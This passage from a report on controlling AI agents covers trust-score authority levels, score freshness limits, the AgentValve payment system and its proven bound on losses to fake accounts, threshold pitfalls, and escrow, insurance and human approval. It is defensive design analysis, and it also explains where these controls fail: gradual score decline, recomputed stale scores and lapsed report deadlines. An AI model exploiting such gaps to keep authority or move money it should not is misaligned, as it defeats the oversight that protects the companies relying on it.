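A rule that cuts authority quickly after a sudden failure can miss a gradual one. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a policy with six levels of authority. An agent moves up one level after three readings in a row clearly above its current level. It moves down as soon as its score, a weighted mix of trust, stability and risk, falls by more than 0.10 from one reading to the next.

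In 100 simulated runs with a sudden deterioration, this policy cut authority two readings sooner than a rule that needed three readings to move in either direction. When the same deterioration was spread over 5 to 20 readings, only four runs contained a drop large enough to trigger a cut. Agents under this policy then held more authority than their scores supported for an average of 16 to 19 of the 20 readings before recovery began, compared with about 10 under the three-reading rule.

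An obvious remedy is to cut authority whenever it stays above the level that the score supports, however gradually the score fell.

### How fresh a score has to be

In the June version of his AGTP specification, Hood recommends a maximum age for a trust score, depending on what the agent is about to do:

| Action | Maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 24 hours |
| Running a task with no outside effect | 1 hour |
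| Changing something outside, such as writing data | 5 minutes |
| Delegating with elevated authority | 1 minute |
| Purchases and other financial transactions | 30 seconds |

A short limit on a score's age is useful when the issuer has just learned something about an agent. If the issuer suspends the agent and sets its score to zero, clients that require a recent score will soon stop accepting the old one.

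But the timestamp records when the issuer computed the score, not when the evidence arrived. An issuer could recompute the invoice agent's 0.995 every 30 seconds from the same 200 jobs, even if the agent had not worked for a year. A wrong payment made this morning might not enter the record until the supplier complains next month. Sato's format is more informative here because it gives the date of the latest evidence behind each score.

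Hood's limits are also hard to reconcile with his advice that issuers refresh the scores of agents that make transactions at least every five minutes. A score refreshed exactly every five minutes would be recent enough for a payment only 10% of the time.

### Limiting what a whole group of fake accounts can take

Capping each agent does not limit the total a fraudster can take by running many agents. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system that limits this total.

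The system records, in money, how far each participant trusts others. Suppose the company trusts its auditor for $500, and the auditor trusts the invoice agent for $300. The company can then send the agent up to $300 by this route. If it sends $200, a program on a blockchain transfers the money and reserves $200 of trust on both links, leaving $300 and $100 available for other payments. What happens next depends on the company's report:

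- A good report releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link worth $200 from the company to the agent.
- A neutral report, or no report before the deadline, releases the reserved trust and adds nothing.
- A bad report permanently removes $200 of trust from both links.

Let H be the honest participants and A all the accounts that fraudsters control. Zhang and colleagues proved that at any moment

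honest payments at risk ≤ total trust on links from H to A

As with a maximum-flow score, fraudsters gain nothing by adding links among their own accounts. AgentValve also prevents two payments from using the same dollar of trust at once, so the 100 fake accounts in Stannat and colleagues' example would have to share $50 of trust instead of taking $50 each.

The proof assumes that the blockchain is secure and that the founding participants, who supply the first links, are honest. It also assumes that honest clients report on each payment before the deadline. The last assumption is doubtful for invoices, where an error can go unnoticed for weeks. If the deadline passes without a report, the program releases the trust and the fraudster can use it again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound limits the money at risk at one moment, not the total that a fraudster can steal over time.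 The bound also covers only payments made through AgentValve, so it would not protect a bank account that the agent could reach directly.

The researchers tested the system on a network of 1,055 participants, built from about six months of Ethereum transactions. Adding as many as 10,000 fake accounts did not change the amount at risk, which is consistent with the proof. Authorising a payment over a single link cost between $0.04 and $0.21.

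The main drawback was that many payments were refused. Of 100 sample payments, 44 were impossible by any route because the network contained too little trust. Even with generous limits on the length and number of routes, only 50 went through. In larger simulated networks with more links, almost all payments went through.

### Three hard cases for a threshold

The simplest way to use a score is to set a cut-off, for example by letting an agent make payments only if its beta score is at least 0.95. Three kinds of agent show what can go wrong.

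If the cut-off for making payments is 0.95, an agent with 18 clean jobs just reaches it, while one with 17 scores 0.947 and may not make payments. The upper bounds on their failure rates are 15% and 16%, so the company has little reason to treat them differently. The expected-loss rule would give them caps of about $65 and $62. A sliding cap also gives an operator less reason to arrange one easy job just to reach the cut-off.

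After completing 200 $50 jobs without a problem, the invoice agent has a score well above the cut-off, which would let it handle a $50,000 payment. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that an agent can do damage before its reputation suffers, and they recommend spending caps, rate limits and circuit breakers.

AgentValve does not solve this problem. Each good report adds the value of the payment to the direct link, so a client that paid an agent $50 for each of 200 good jobs would trust it for $10,000. The agent could then take all $10,000 in one payment.

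The company could raise the cap in steps. If it started at $500 and doubled the cap after every 200 clean jobs close to the current limit, the cap would pass $50,000 after 1,400 jobs. By then the company would have evidence about large payments as well as small ones. But a dishonest operator could wait until the cap was high and then steal, so the cap should also stay below what the operator would lose by stealing, including any deposit.

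If every client requires a trust score of at least 0.95, an agent that starts at 0.5 cannot get its first job, so it can never earn a record. Allen and colleagues note that requiring a reputation can favour established agents.

A new agent can start by working without any power to act. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes four levels of trust. At the lowest, "shadow", the agent only drafts actions. At the second, a person approves each draft, and at the third, the agent acts and a person checks a sample. At the highest, the agent acts freely and people audit its work afterwards. An agent has a separate level for each skill, so it could read invoices freely while only drafting payments.

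The company could have a new agent draft payments for 200 invoices that its staff are paying anyway. If every draft were correct, this would give the same 1.5% bound on the error rate without putting any money at risk. The test would not show what the operator might do once the agent could move real money.

AgentValve lets newcomers buy their initial trust. A provider that pays a non-refundable $100 fee receives $100 of trust from a founding participant. A fraudster therefore cannot profit by stealing that first $100, but honest newcomers have to pay the fee too.

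### Paying for protection instead of relying on trust

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that other industries seldom rely on trust alone. Builders post performance bonds, doctors carry liability insurance, and online marketplaces hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. The paper proposes similar protections for agents, depending on what the client has to hand over before it can check the work.

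**Escrow** is enough when only the agent's fee is at stake. A third party holds the fee until someone has verified the work, so the agent waits longer for its money. Escrow gives the invoice company little protection, because withholding a $1 fee would not recover a $50,000 payment sent to the wrong account.

**Insurance** suits jobs where the agent handles the client's money. An underwriter estimates the risk and agrees to cover specified failures in return for a premium. It may also require a deposit from the operator. The premium has to cover the expected loss as well as the underwriter's costs and profit. If the underwriter assumed a 1.5% failure rate, covering a $500 payment would cost more than $7 and use up most of the company's $10 saving. Covering a $50,000 payment would cost more than $740. Insurance replaces a rare large loss with a regular smaller cost, which could be worth it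 for a firm that could not survive the large loss. The underwriter still has to estimate the failure rate, and Hua and colleagues leave the method to whoever uses their standard.

**Human approval** takes staff time. At $30 an hour, a two-minute check costs $1. If the checker catches 80% of bad payments, the expected loss on a $50,000 payment falls from $740 to about $150. That is still more than a $10 saving, so the checker would have to catch nearly all bad payments to justify it.

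How the software asks for approval also matters. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends describing the actual effect of an action. A manager is more likely to spot a problem in "Pay $50,000 to an account we have never used" than in "Continue?". Tomašev and colleagues warn that people slow the work down and miss errors when they have to check long records of an agent's reasoning. The company could require a manager's approval only for payments above $500.

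Reversible actions give people time to correct a mistake. The company could hold every payment for a day so staff can cancel it. Suppliers would wait longer for their money, and the delay would help only if someone noticed the error within that day. Completed blockchain payments are final, so the company would have to add the delay before the agent sends the money.
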